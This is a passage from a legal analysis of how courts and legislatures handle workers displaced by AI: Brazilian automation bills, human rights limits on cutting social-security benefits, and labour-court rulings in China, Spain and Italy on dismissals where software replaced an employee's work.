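Bill 1091/2019 would go furthest. Since a 2022 Supreme Federal Court ruling, Brazilian employers have had to involve the union before a mass dismissal. The bill would require this earlier, before a company adopts the technology, whether or not it plans to dismiss anyone, so it could cover a firm that intends to stop hiring juniors. In redeployment, women would have priority, followed by apprentices, older workers and people with the most dependants.

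The same bill provides for a higher rate of a tax on company revenue that helps fund unemployment insurance, but the government would have to propose a separate law to create that rate. Employers would pay it if automation led to collective dismissals that pushed their staff turnover above the average for their sector. Using the sector average is a serious flaw, because if every bank replaced its clerks in the same year, the average would rise and many of the banks would pay nothing extra.

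Bill 4035/2019 sets the compensation at a minimum of three times the worker's highest monthly pay in the last year, on top of what she would receive anyway. If a bank dismissed 200 clerks who earn 4,000 reais a month and whose best month was 4,500, each would get at least 13,500 reais, or 2.7 million in total. The bank would save that much in wages in about three and a half months, ignoring the cost of the software. A payment of that size would help a clerk through a few months without work, but would rarely change the bank's decision. The six months' notice might matter more, since it gives the union time to negotiate.

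Ciro Nogueira, a senator from the right-wing Progressistas party, proposed Bill 1102/2026. According to the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1102, de 2026* (2026), the bill would add the chapter to the part of the labour code with special rules protecting women and minors, expressly to give effect to Article 7, XXVII. The official summary does not list the duties the bill would place on employers. As of August 2026, five months after its introduction, the Senate's leadership had not sent it to a committee.

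Brazil's general AI bill, No. 2338/2023, is better known but would do less for displaced workers. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it was still before the Chamber of Deputies when the Court ruled. On jobs, the Senate's version mainly directs public authorities to draw up guidelines for reducing displacement, encouraging training and supporting collective bargaining. A company could comply with the bill and still replace its staff without notice or extra payment. If the Court applied Zanin's reasoning about the digital education law, passing the bill would probably not end the omission either, because guidelines for officials give workers no protection they could claim.

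### What the ruling constrains

The ruling binds Congress but requires nothing of employers, and it does not suspend any deployment during the 24 months. A displaced worker could ask for a writ of injunction, but she would face Barroso's objection that the Court does not know what rules to apply. The Court applied the private-sector strike law to civil servants, but Brazil has no law on automation that it could borrow in the same way.

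Congress almost certainly cannot ban replacing workers with AI. Barroso's sentence about technological progress appears in the official summary of the judgment, and Dino and Mendes also rejected the idea of preventing automation. That sentence is part of the reasoning, since the order only declares the omission and sets the deadline. But if Congress passed a general ban, it would risk having the same justices strike it down.

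Congress can still decide what conditions to place on automation, but the ruling does not oblige it to impose any. Dino wrote that the law should establish in what circumstances automation is allowed, "under what conditions" and within what limits. He presented the two 2019 bills, with their duties to bargain and give notice, as examples of a proper balance. An employers' association would quote Barroso's sentence against such duties, but Dino's opinion is a good answer, as is Barroso's own inclusion of bargaining among the main protective measures.

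A law could also make employers pay. The bills Dino cited with approval include compensation and a higher tax on turnover, but no justice said the constitution requires either.

Measures that soften the effects, such as training and income support, have the widest backing among the justices. Congress could probably comply by passing a statute containing only these measures, provided it dealt specifically with workers who lose out to automation. A token law could be challenged, because Brazilian procedure also allows a case over a partial omission, and Dino accepted the Prosecutor-General's argument that the constitution forbids insufficient protection. But the judgment sets no standard for how much protection is sufficient. A claimant who challenged a weak training law would therefore have to argue that it was inadequate, as the claimants in *Mazibuko* did about the amount of water, and would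 have a much harder case than the one the Prosecutor-General won.

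## Defending benefits when automation shrinks the funds behind them

In the Brazilian automation case, Justice Flávio Dino raised a problem that retraining alone would not solve. He told the Supremo Tribunal Federal that a pension system in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners cannot survive unless new contributors keep joining. Brazilians are also living longer, so the number of pensions is rising even without automation. That same week Congress had refused to raise taxes on online betting, and Dino concluded that the sums do not add up. He was discussing pensions, but unemployment insurance is even more exposed, because each dismissal removes a contributor and adds a claimant.

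Suppose that a country's employers pay 100 billion a year in wages, and that a 20 per cent contribution on those wages funds 20 billion of benefits. AI then reduces the wage bill by 6 per cent, so the contribution raises only 18.8 billion. Meanwhile benefits cost 10 per cent more, or 22 billion, because more people are out of work. The fund is short by 3.2 billion, which is 14.5 per cent of its spending. Nothing on this scale has happened because of AI so far, but the government in the example would have to choose between unpleasant options:

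| How the government closes the gap | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Higher contributions | 23.4 per cent of wages instead of 20 |
| Lower benefits | 14.5 per cent off every payment |
| Half from each | A 21.7 per cent contribution and a 7.3 per cent cut |
| Money from other taxes | 3.2 billion, a little over half of the fall in wages |

If employers pay the whole contribution, the first option makes each worker 2.8 per cent more expensive and gives employers another reason to automate. A finance ministry may therefore prefer to cut benefits, and human rights law addresses such cuts much more fully than the job losses that caused them.

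### The UN Committee's test

To overcome the presumption against retrogressive measures such as benefit cuts, a state has to pass the test in General Comment 19 of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. It must prove that it considered all the alternatives most carefully, and that the cut is justified in the light of all the Covenant rights and the full use of its available resources. The Committee looks at six things:

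- whether there was a reasonable justification;
- whether the state examined alternatives comprehensively;
- whether the people affected genuinely took part in examining the measures and the alternatives;
- whether the cut discriminates, directly or indirectly;
- whether it has a sustained impact on the right to social security, affects acquired rights unreasonably or leaves anyone below the minimum essential level;
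- whether an independent national body reviewed it.

A state cannot avoid its obligations by letting the fund run out of money, because the Committee also lists failure to keep state pension schemes financially sustainable as a violation.

During the European debt crisis, the Committee's chair restated the test in a letter to governments dated 16 May 2012. An austerity policy had to be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and it had to protect the minimum core. The chair also expected governments to use all possible measures, "including tax measures", to support social transfers. The requirement that the policy be temporary matters most for AI, because nobody can promise that a fall in wages caused by automation will be temporary.

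### Cuts made without looking for alternatives

Latvia's government faced a much worse version of the example in 2009. The economy shrank by more than 18 per cent in a year, wages fell, unemployment rose, and the number of people with social insurance dropped by 12.3 per cent. In June, parliament cut old-age pensions until the end of 2012, by 70 per cent for pensioners who still worked and by 10 per cent for the rest. More than 9,000 pensioners complained to the Constitutional Court before it asked people to stop (Magone 2009, *Constitutional Court overrules government on pensions*).

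In *Judgment on behalf of the Republic of Latvia* (2009), the Constitutional Court of Latvia accepted that balancing the insurance fund was a legitimate aim and that the cuts would help, but it struck down both cuts because parliament had not properly looked for a milder solution. The welfare ministry admitted that it had had no time to consider alternatives. The bill's explanatory note stated that nobody had consulted experts and that the cuts might be unconstitutional.

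The judges also objected to how the cuts worked. Every pensioner lost at least 10 per cent, however small the pension. A pensioner with a small part-time job could lose more in pension than she earned, and had about two weeks to decide whether to leave a job that required a month's notice. Parliament had also rejected a proposal to pay the money back later.

The government said that its lenders, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Commission, had required the cuts. The judges found no evidence of this. The lenders had asked for savings, and the cabinet had offered to take them from pensions. The judges blamed much of the deficit on an earlier political choice to pay a new parental benefit from the fund, starting in 2008, without raising contributions. The benefit was budgeted at about 83 million lats for 2009, nearly as much as the 88 million that the cuts would save that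 year. The fund also had a reserve for years when contributions fell short, which still held 767 million lats in December.

The Court ordered the government to restore full pensions by March 2010 and repay what it had withheld. DW's *No pension cuts* (2009) reported that the ruling cast doubt on a 7.5 billion euro bailout. But the US embassy, in a cable published as Scoop's *Latvia*, put the repayment at about 180 million dollars and thought the ruling complicated the budget without wrecking it.

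The European Committee of Social Rights reached a similar result on Greek pensions in December 2012, on a complaint from a pensioners' federation. Between 2010 and 2011, Greece replaced the extra monthly payments at Christmas, Easter and in summer with a flat 800 euros a year for most older pensioners and nothing for those on high pensions. It also put a rising levy on larger pensions and took 20 per cent of the part of any main pension above 1,200 euros a month. The Council of Europe's *Federation of employed pensioners of Greece (IKA–ETAM) v. Greece* (2014) records that the Committee found a breach of Article 12§3 of the 1961 Social Charter, under which states try to raise social security progressively to a higher level.

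The Committee accepted that some of the cuts would have been lawful on their own. It objected to their combined effect, because the government had not studied what they would do to vulnerable pensioners or discussed them properly with pensioners' organizations. The Committee did not accept the loan agreement as an excuse.

According to Greek Reporter, Greece's top administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that the pension cuts of 2010 and 2011 were legal and those of 2012 were not. The 2012 cuts included 5 to 20 per cent off total pensions above 1,000 euros a month. The judges thought the government could act without detailed studies at the start of the crisis, but had had time to do them two years later. They also held that the state should support the pension funds if the funds could not afford to restore the payments.

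Governments will find it harder to justify rushed benefit cuts in response to AI than in response to a banking crisis. Automation reduces contributions over years, and ministries can already model the effect on their funds. A government that publishes forecasts of job losses and then rushes through benefit cuts would have a weaker case than Latvia's did, because Latvia's economy had collapsed suddenly.

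### Cuts that fell on the wrong people

Portugal tried something close to the second option in the table. Its 2013 budget imposed a 6 per cent charge on unemployment benefit and a 5 per cent charge on sickness benefit, at a time when about 17 per cent of the workforce was unemployed. Portugal's Constitutional Court struck down both charges in ruling 187/2013 (Tribunal Constitucional, 2013), finding them disproportionate because they applied to even the lowest payments. Someone on the usual minimum unemployment benefit of 419 euros a month lost about 25 euros.

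Article 115 of the 2014 budget brought the charges back, this time exempting people on the minimum (legal note *Nota Fundamentacao juridico constitucional OE2014*, 2014). The Court struck them down again in ruling 413/2014 because they still took money from people just above the minimum and the government had not shown that this was necessary. Quimbee's *Ruling No. 413/14*, a case summary for law students, notes that Portuguese law regards unemployment benefit as compensation for the state's failure to fulfil the right to work. On that view, charging the unemployed to repair the unemployment fund makes them pay part of the compensation the state owes them.

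The 2013 ruling also covered public employees and pensioners, who had lost most or all of their holiday bonus. The Tribunal Constitucional asked whether the government had shared the burden fairly. The judges accepted that the government could ask more of public employees than of others, within limits. In the first year, it could argue that only pay cuts would bring quick savings. By the third consecutive budget, that argument was no longer enough, and the government needed figures showing why alternatives would not work. The judges added that recession and unemployment call for general economic measures and do not justify a heavier burden on one group.

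This reasoning would help in an AI downturn, because the people who are easiest to charge are rarely those who gain from automation. A government that took the whole 3.2 billion from claimants, and nothing extra from the companies that had saved on wages, would struggle to justify that as fair sharing.

### Cuts that survived

The European Court of Human Rights has been much more lenient. *Koufaki and ADEDY v. Greece* (2013) concerned a law that cut public-sector pay by 12 to 30 per cent, according to the text on the legal database Lexploria. Ioanna Koufaki, a lawyer in the Greek Ombudsman's office, saw her monthly pay fall from about 2,436 euros to 1,886, a loss of 23 per cent. The judges rejected the case as manifestly ill-founded without a full hearing. They reasoned that she still had enough to live on, that Greece was in an exceptional crisis, and that the existence of alternatives did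 not by itself make the law unjustified.

*Koufaki* is the best precedent for a government defending cuts, but it concerned the right to property, which protects what people already have and leaves states wide discretion over economic policy. The same Court ruled against Iceland in *Kjartan Ásmundsson* (2004), after a reform took away a disabled former seaman's entire pension. Most of the other claimants kept theirs, and the judges thought it unfair for a small group to bear so much of the burden. The Court would probably accept a 14.5 per cent cut for everyone, but it might not accept ending all payments to one small category of the unemployed.

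Portugal's pensioners also lost on one point when the 2013 ruling upheld a "solidarity" charge on pensions above 1,350 euros a month. The charge started at 3.5 per cent and reached 40 per cent on the top slice of the largest pensions. In ruling 572/2014, the Tribunal Constitucional (2014) upheld an extended version, recalling that the exceptional emergency and the charge's temporary nature had justified it.

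The UN Committee also accepted a reduction in *López Rodríguez v. Spain* (2016), finding no violation when Spain reduced a prisoner's non-contributory disability benefit to reflect the food and lodging that the prison provided. He had not paid for the benefit, and the state was already meeting those needs.

### The floor under benefits

Germany's Constitutional Court has given the strongest protection to people with the lowest incomes. In February 2010 it ruled on Hartz IV, the basic benefit for people without enough income, which had paid a single adult in western Germany 345 euros a month when it began in 2005. The court derived a right to a subsistence minimum from human dignity and the principle of the social state. This right covers physical survival and a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life, and it does not depend on contributions.

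The judges objected to how the government had calculated the 345 euros, though they did not find the amount clearly too low. The government had used statistics on what poor households spend and then departed from them without good reason. It had also set the rate for young children at 60 per cent of the adult rate without studying what children need. Parliament had to recalculate by the end of the year. The standard rate then rose by only 5 euros, from 359 to 364, so winning this kind of case is unlikely to bring a claimant much money at first.

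In November 2019 the same court considered sanctions on people who refused work or training. A job centre had cut a man's benefit by 30 per cent after he turned down a warehouse job, and by 60 per cent after he failed to use a voucher for a work trial. The court allowed the 30 per cent sanction, provided that officials could make exceptions for hardship and restore the money once the person cooperated. It rejected cuts of 60 and 100 per cent under the existing rules because the government had no good evidence that they worked. It left open the possibility of withdrawing the whole benefit from someone who refuses, without good reason, a real and reasonable job that would cover their subsistence.

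The 2019 ruling could matter a good deal if governments rely on retraining. Officials could require a former translator to take a course and impose a limited sanction if she refused. But refusing a course differs from refusing a job that would support her, and if AI has removed most of the jobs she could do, officials will have fewer such jobs to offer.

Latvia's Constitutional Court has also enforced a minimum for people outside the insurance system. According to Pension Policy International's *Constitutional Court rules benefits for pensioners are inappropriate in Latvia*, the court annulled, effective January 2021, a state benefit rate of only 64.03 euros a month for some older people.

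A floor also limits what a government can save by cutting insurance. Suppose a worker receives 1,000 a month in unemployment benefit and the subsistence minimum is 900. A 14.5 per cent cut leaves her with 855, so the state has to add 45 from general taxes. It saves 100 instead of 145, and it would save nothing on someone whose benefit was already at the minimum.

### If the loss of wages is permanent

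Governments described most of the cuts that courts allowed as temporary. The Latvian judges would have considered a temporary reduction if parliament had provided for repayment and treated poorer pensioners more gently. If AI permanently reduces the share of income that goes to wages, no government could honestly promise to repay what it cut.

A permanent cut therefore needs a different defence, and two Portuguese cases show how hard it can be to make one. In December 2013 the Constitutional Court unanimously rejected a 10 per cent cut in existing civil service pensions. In August 2014 it rejected a permanent charge of 2 to 3.5 per cent on pensions above 1,000 euros a month. In both cases the judges thought the government had taken money from people who had relied on their pensions, but had not properly reformed the system.

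A reform that is phased in slowly and applies mainly to future claimants would have a much better chance in court. After the Latvian ruling, ESCR-Net reports, the IMF pressed the government to raise the retirement age in steps from 62 to 65. Such increases are lawful in most countries, but they move the cost from today's pensioners to people still working. In an AI downturn, that would include the young workers who have already lost the most from the fall in hiring.

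The rulings on cuts do the least for people who never paid into a fund. A graduate who has not found a first job, or a freelance illustrator outside the insurance scheme, has no benefit for the government to cut. They have to rely on whatever minimum national law guarantees, if any. General Comment 19 helps them in principle, because the UN Committee expects states to set up non-contributory schemes for people who cannot contribute enough. But they would be asking for something new, so they would have to show that the state had done too little, which is harder than making it justify a cut.

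None of these rulings protects jobs. Even the Portuguese view that unemployment benefit is compensation assumes that the state may fail to provide work as long as it compensates the unemployed.

### Do the rulings push states to tax AI or capital?

Court rulings push governments to consider taxes before cutting benefits, but no court has ordered a tax on AI or on capital. Members of parliament who challenged Latvia's benefit cuts suggested collecting existing taxes better, raising them or introducing new ones. The judges endorsed none of these ideas, but objected that nobody had seriously analysed the alternatives. A government that cut benefits in an AI downturn without calculating how much a higher tax on profits would raise would be making the same mistake. If it did the calculation and gave good reasons for rejecting the tax, most courts would probably accept its choice.

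The Portuguese reasoning goes a little further, because the Tribunal Constitucional regards the tax system as the normal way to share public costs equally. But the Court also upheld the 2013 budget's 3.5 per cent surcharge on income tax, which fell mostly on wages and pensions. Judges who insist on fair taxation may therefore get more taxes on labour, which would be a poor response to automation.

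The UN Committee comes closest to requiring taxes on capital. In General Comment 24 (2017), it criticized states that lower corporate tax rates solely to attract investors, because this encourages a race to the bottom and leaves every state with less money for Covenant rights. A government that cut unemployment benefit and taxes on data centres in the same year would struggle to show that it had made full use of its resources.

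A tax aimed specifically at AI has practical problems. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a levy on the value that software and robots add. Companies would pay more if they replaced workers and less if they trained them. Part of the revenue would reduce payroll taxes, which would address the risk that higher contributions speed up automation. But Syed and colleagues concede that existing accounting cannot separate the value added by an AI system from the value added by the people working with it, and their workaround relies on detailed records of individual tasks. The paper includes a plan for testing the levy, but no evidence yet that a tax office could run it.

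A broader tax on profits or consumption would not require measuring AI's contribution, but it might still miss part of the money. In the example, wages fall by 6 billion. Some of that becomes profit for local employers, some becomes lower prices, and some goes to the companies that sell the AI. If those companies are abroad, the state with the shortfall may struggle to tax them.

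## Challenging a dismissal when AI takes over the job

In most countries, a worker whose employer replaces her with software can ask a labour court to rule that the dismissal was unlawful, without waiting for the government to tax AI or repair its unemployment fund. Several workers in China have won such cases since 2025. A designer in Rome lost her case over what the Italian press called the country's first dismissal because of AI.

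### The legal test

The ILO's Termination of Employment Convention and Article 24 of the revised European Social Charter both require, in almost the same terms, that an employer have a valid reason for dismissal related to the worker's capacity or conduct or to the "operational requirements" of the business. A clerk whose tasks go to an AI system can usually still do them and has done nothing wrong, so her employer has to rely on operational requirements.

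The Convention allows employers to cut jobs for technological reasons, among others. Under Article 9, a tribunal must be able to check that the employer's stated reason is the real one, but each state decides whether the tribunal may also ask if the reason is good enough. Much of the disagreement between courts about AI dismissals results from that choice. An employer who really has installed the software will usually win if judges only check that the reason is genuine, but if they can also decide whether it is good enough, the worker can argue that saving money is not.

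The Convention does not require an employer to offer the worker another post before dismissal, although the non-binding recommendation that accompanies it suggests transfers and retraining as ways to avoid dismissals. Some national laws are stricter. In Germany, according to *AI代替人类员工?* (德闻, 2026), an employer who dismisses for business reasons must show that the post is permanently gone, that the business decision was reasonable and that the worker could not move to another job in the company.

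The worker should also get reasonable notice and be able to appeal to an impartial body, and an employer planning many dismissals at once must consult workers' representatives. If the employer had no valid reason to dismiss her, she is entitled to reinstatement or "adequate compensation". Under the Convention, even a worker who is lawfully dismissed should normally receive severance pay, unemployment benefit or both.

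About 35 states have ratified the Convention, including Spain, France and Portugal but not Italy, Germany or China. Article 24 binds Spain and Italy. Neither text binds the Chinese courts, which have so far protected workers replaced by AI best.

### Zhou's case in Hangzhou

Zhou joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month. He checked AI models' answers to users and filtered out illegal content and breaches of privacy. In early 2025 the company decided that the models could do this checking, and offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, it ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan, according to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), which draws on the court's file.

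The company said it dismissed Zhou because of restructuring and reduced staffing needs. He learned only during arbitration that the company thought AI had made him redundant, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. The arbitrators ruled for him. The company sued in a district court in August 2025, lost, and lost again on appeal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case on 28 April 2026, just before International Workers' Day, in a set of model cases about AI companies and their workers. Chinese courts use model cases as guidance, not as binding precedents.

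Chinese law does not let an employer dismiss someone simply because it no longer needs the post. The company had to use Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which requires a "major change in the objective circumstances" on which the contract was based. The change must make the contract impossible to perform, and the employer must have tried and failed to agree new terms with the worker. The court found against the company on all of this:

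- A major change typically means something like a relocation or a merger. The company had not shown "business downsizing or operational difficulties", in the court's words as quoted in KPBS's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*. The judge, Shi Guoqiang, found that it had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper.
- The company had not proved that the contract had become impossible to perform.
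- A job with a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

The first of these findings is less secure than it looks. Companies also choose to relocate or merge, so choice alone does not distinguish adopting AI from those changes. The stronger argument is that a relocation can leave a worker with no workplace to go to, whereas a cheaper AI substitute does not stop him from doing his job.

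Article 41 of the same law has separate rules for layoffs of at least 20 people or a tenth of the staff. An employer that needs to make cuts this large may cite a major technological innovation as grounds if it has first tried to vary the contracts. It must explain the plan to the union or the staff 30 days ahead and report it to the labour authority, and it then owes only ordinary severance. So a company might lawfully replace 200 quality checkers with AI even though it could not replace Zhou alone. None of the published AI cases has tested this.

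### What Zhou received

The courts awarded Zhou just over 260,000 yuan, and press reports differ on whether this came on top of the 311,695 yuan. 德闻 describes the award as double severance, which suggests it was the whole sum. ACS's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle* calls it "further compensation", and eHangzhou writes that Zhou had claimed additional compensation.

The arithmetic strongly favours the second reading. Ordinary severance in China is one month's average pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners, as BCLP's *PRC legal update termination of employment in China* explains. An employer that dismisses unlawfully owes double. Suppose the 311,695 yuan consisted of severance plus one month's pay of 25,000 in place of notice:

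| Step | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Ordinary severance: 311,695 − 25,000 | 286,695 |
| Double severance | 573,390 |
| Still owed after deducting the 311,695 already paid | 261,695 |

That matches the reported award. Zhou also seems unlikely to have spent more than a year fighting for less than the company had offered him.

The severance of 286,695 yuan is about eleven and a half months' pay, which implies eleven and a half years of service, but his start date suggests only two and a half. Earlier service with a related company might explain the difference, since Chinese courts count it if the employer arranged the move, but the published accounts do not mention any.

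Zhou probably received a total of about 573,000 yuan, or 23 months' wages. The company saves 25,000 yuan a month by not employing him, so it recovers that amount in just under two years, ignoring the cost of the software and the company's social insurance contributions. If the dismissal had been lawful, this would have taken twelve and a half months.

### Other Chinese rulings

Beijing's labour authorities had published a similar case four months earlier, on 26 December 2025. A man named Liu had collected map data by hand since July 2009. His employer switched to automated collection with AI in early 2024 (Taylor Wessing, 2026) and dismissed him at the end of that year. According to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026), Beijing's guidelines reserve "major change" for events that an employer cannot foresee or control, such as natural disasters.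 The arbitrators held that the company had chosen AI to stay competitive and was passing the risk on to Liu.

A Guangzhou case published in June 2026 leaves employers more room. A company abolished a graphic designer's post, arguing that AI could do the work, and created a new post for a designer who would handle whole projects. The company claimed it had offered the graphic designer the new post orally but could not prove it. It had paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of notice, and the courts ordered it to pay another 35,000.

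Judge Chen Shiyuan explained that AI replacement could sometimes count as a major change, according to 光明网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026). A court would have to find that the technology had taken over that kind of job to a degree the employer could not resist, foresee or reasonably control, that the work had permanently disappeared, and that neither training nor a transfer could save the contract. This company still needed designers, so its argument failed. But AI now does far more than when most of these employers acted, and a company whose customers have all stopped paying for human translation could make a serious argument under Chen's test. That argument might still fail because the change must be unforeseeable, and by now every employer can anticipate AI.

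In the latest case, from Yantai in Shandong province, the company lost largely because its evidence was insufficient. It had told a cashier, employed since 2015, that smarter financial software had made the post unnecessary. 水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工 法院：用人单位构成违法解除劳动合同* (2026) reports that the company produced contracts and internal resolutions, but the court thought these proved only how it had made the decision, not that the upgrade necessarily eliminated the post. Other people were still working in the finance department. The company had judged the cashier unsuitable for its vacancies before the talks began, and said during them that it would not pursue a transfer. Its own union had objected in writing. The court ordered the company to pay 78,000 yuan on top of the severance it had already paid.

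In the Yantai case, the employer had to prove its claim that AI had taken the job, whereas a union that sues the state has the burden of proof itself. This helps workers, but it also gives Chinese companies a reason not to mention AI. An employer could instead cite falling orders or poor performance, and the worker would then have to expose the real reason, as Zhou managed to do in arbitration.

Judges in these cases have also advised employers on what to do instead. The Yantai court recommended consultation, transfer and training, in that order, and warned against using a transfer to push someone out. So far this is only advice. An employer that followed it and still had no work for the person would be in a much better position than any of the losing companies. Chinese courts have not yet published a case with those facts.

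### A bot in Las Palmas

In September 2019 the Juzgado de lo Social Nº 10 de Las Palmas (2019), a labour court in the Canary Islands, ruled for an accounting clerk at the hotel company Lopesan. She had worked there since 2006, matching customers' payments to invoices and chasing unpaid bills. In December 2018 the company bought a licence for a bot, a program that carries out repetitive office tasks, and on 29 March 2019 it dismissed her, citing technical, organizational and production reasons.

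The dismissal letter stated that the bot had taken over 70 per cent of these tasks and chased a debt in 55 seconds instead of 15 minutes. The judge, Javier Ercilla García, found that the company had proved none of this. Its expert had copied the figures from a Deloitte presentation, and the court never saw the underlying data. The bot handled only 7 of about 500 clients. Witnesses agreed that these were the biggest, but the court had no figures for the time they took, so her workload might have fallen by as little as 1.4 per cent.

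That was enough to decide the case. The ruling became famous for what the judge called a digression, on whether cheaper automation could ever justify such a dismissal. He reasoned that dismissal for technical reasons is an exceptional procedure with reduced severance, meant to help a company through difficulties. Lopesan had no such difficulties until it created a surplus of staff by buying the bot. He cited forecasts that automation threatened at least 35 per cent of Spanish jobs, whereas the crisis of 2008 to 2012 had destroyed 8.2 per cent. He argued that a procedure that could cover a third of all jobs was no longer exceptional, and that allowing such dismissals would reduce the right to work in order to enlarge the freedom of enterprise.

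This is the clearest use of the right to work against automation in these rulings, but it is legally weak. The judge relied on a dissenting opinion from 2006 and acknowledged that Parliament had relaxed the rules in 2012 by removing the requirement that a dismissal be necessary. The forecasts have the same flaw as the ILO's exposure figures. *Robotization/automation and objective dismissal for technical reasons (Art. 52 c ET)* (2020), an article in a Spanish labour law journal, criticized the ruling for allowing such dismissals only in companies in difficulty.

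Spanish judges have mostly not followed it. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz, a labour law professor, argues in *Inteligencia artificial y reestructuraciones (suspensivas y extintivas) de la plantilla* (2026) that the reasoning does not fit the current statute. He lists rulings from before and after 2019 that upheld dismissals when companies introduced accounting, data or drawing software. In September 2025 the high court of Castile and León upheld a dismissal at a translation firm whose clients had started using AI to translate for themselves. Because that employer had lost customers to AI rather than chosen to adopt it, it might have won even under the test in Guangzhou. Workers still win when the employer's evidence is poor. In 2019 the high court in Madrid rejected nine dismissals at a printing company that had replaced three machines with two, because the company had not shown that it needed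 that many fewer workers.

### A designer in Rome

The Rome case involved much less AI than its reputation suggests. The claimant was a graphic designer at a cybersecurity company from March 2022 until it dismissed her in May 2023. The Tribunale di Roma (2025) required the employer to prove that it had a genuine business need, that this need caused the dismissal, and that it had no other post for her.

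The judge, Paola Lucarelli, found all three. The company had lost its funding, faced eviction for unpaid rent and entered a formal procedure for businesses in crisis. It decided to keep its software developers and security analysts and to cut design and marketing. AI came up mainly in the testimony of the marketing manager, who said that he had begun to use AI tools when the company started shrinking, because they were good, quick and cheap, and that he had gradually taken over the designer's work. The designer's other options were developer or analyst posts, for which she had no training, and web design, which the court regarded as a different profession. All these posts were occupied. By February 2024 she had found another design job and dropped her request for reinstatement.

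Bellini and Nigro (2026), in *Ammesso l'impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale*, read the ruling as accepting AI as part of a genuine reorganization. The judgment does not decide whether a financially healthy company could have done the same to save money. Such a company probably could, because in 2016 Italy's highest court, the Corte di Cassazione, held that an employer may reorganize to become more efficient or profitable without proving that it is in difficulty. Lopesan would therefore have had a better chance in Rome if it had documented its figures.

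An Italian employer must still look for another post for the worker, but there will be fewer posts to find as companies automate more of their office work. Presutto (2026), in *Licenziamento e automazione intelligente*, argues that this duty is no longer enough and that employers should have to retrain people as well. Retraining would have helped the designer only if she could have become a web designer in a few months. A clerk whose employer automates the whole back office would have to retrain for a quite different job.

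Zhou would probably have lost in Australia too. The labour lawyer Joellen Riley told ACS that employers there may dismiss workers when they introduce new technology, as long as they consult, pay redundancy entitlements and do not use the technology to hide discrimination. Australian law defines unfair dismissal to exclude genuine redundancies.

### How much of this is human rights law?

Courts reviewing these dismissals have so far relied very little on socioeconomic human rights law. The Chinese rulings rest on the Labour Contract Law. China ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in 2001, and its constitution mentions a right to work, but its courts do not enforce either directly, and the reported reasoning refers to neither. The Rome judgment applies a 1966 statute on dismissals. Only the Las Palmas judge relied on the right to work, and only after he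 had decided the case on the evidence. He had some support from Spain's Constitutional Court, which held in 1981 that this right includes not being dismissed without just cause, but that leaves open whether replacing a worker with AI is a just cause.

The main international ruling has the same gap. In 1989 a Peruvian factory dismissed Alfredo Lagos del Campo after he accused its management, in a magazine interview, of interfering in elections to a workers' body. An appeal court upheld the dismissal. In *Lagos del Campo v. Peru* (2017), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Peru had violated his freedom of expression and a right to job stability under Article 26 of the American Convention. The judges added that nobody has a right to stay in a post indefinitely, but the employer must give sufficient reasons for a dismissal, and the worker must be able to challenge them before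 authorities who check that they are not arbitrary.

A worker replaced by AI in Peru or Colombia could use Lagos del Campo v. Peru if the national courts refused to examine her employer's reasons. The case would help her much less if the courts examined those reasons and accepted that software was cheaper. Lagos del Campo's employer had punished him for speaking out, and a dismissal for that reason is far easier to challenge than one genuinely meant to save money.

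Human rights law has had more effect on compensation. The European Committee of Social Rights interprets Article 24 as requiring compensation that covers the worker's loss and is high enough to deter the employer. It has therefore found that legal ceilings on compensation breached the Charter in Finland (2016), Italy (2019), France (2022) and Spain (2024). The ceiling was 24 months' pay in Finland and Spain and 20 in France, and workers with short service were entitled to far less. The Committee objected that a fixed ceiling can fall below the worker's real loss and lets employers budget for an unlawful dismissal.

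National courts are divided. The French Cour de cassation refused to apply the article between private parties. Spain's Supreme Court has also refused to award more than the statutory sum, in two rulings by the full chamber, according to Beltran de Heredia Ruiz. The second, in July 2025, drew two dissents. Italy's Constitutional Court has gone further. In 2018 it cited Article 24 when it struck down a formula that tied compensation strictly to length of service. In June 2025 it removed a six-month ceiling on compensation for small companies, according to the journal Lavoro e previdenza oggi (2025).

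If judges wanted compensation to deter employers, they might compare the award with what the employer gained. By its own figures, Lopesan paid 28,412 euros a year to employ the clerk and 12,900 for the bot, so it saved about 15,500 a year even if the bot replaced nobody else. Over five years that is 77,500 euros, nearly three times what the court awarded her. No court has calculated compensation this way, and Article 24 would support it only if the dismissal had no valid reason, so the designer in Rome could not have used it. In 2016 the same Committee also rejected a complaint that Finland made it too easy to dismiss people on economic grounds, so it seems unlikely to rule that replacing someone with AI is never a valid reason.

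### The price of a replacement

The published sums allow a rough comparison of what an employer pays after a lawful dismissal and after losing in court.

| Worker | If the dismissal is lawful | After the ruling | Total in months of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Hangzhou | 311,695 yuan | About 573,000 yuan | 23 |
| Designer, Guangzhou | About 41,000 yuan | About 76,000 yuan | About 9 |
| Clerk, Las Palmas | About 14,700 euros | 28,305 euros | 16 |
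| Designer, Rome | Notice and accrued end-of-service pay | The same, as she lost | None extra |

(The figure for a lawful dismissal in Las Palmas applies the Spanish rule of 20 days' pay per year of service to her daily wage of 57.59 euros.)

None of the three losing employers had to give the job back. Lopesan could choose between reinstating the clerk and paying her, and the Chinese workers had claimed money. Zhou's employer could have accepted a total cost of two years of his salary and gone ahead with the dismissal, and if AI keeps getting cheaper, more employers will find that worthwhile. The ruling still got Zhou 10 months' pay more than he was offered, and other workers can use it when they bargain.

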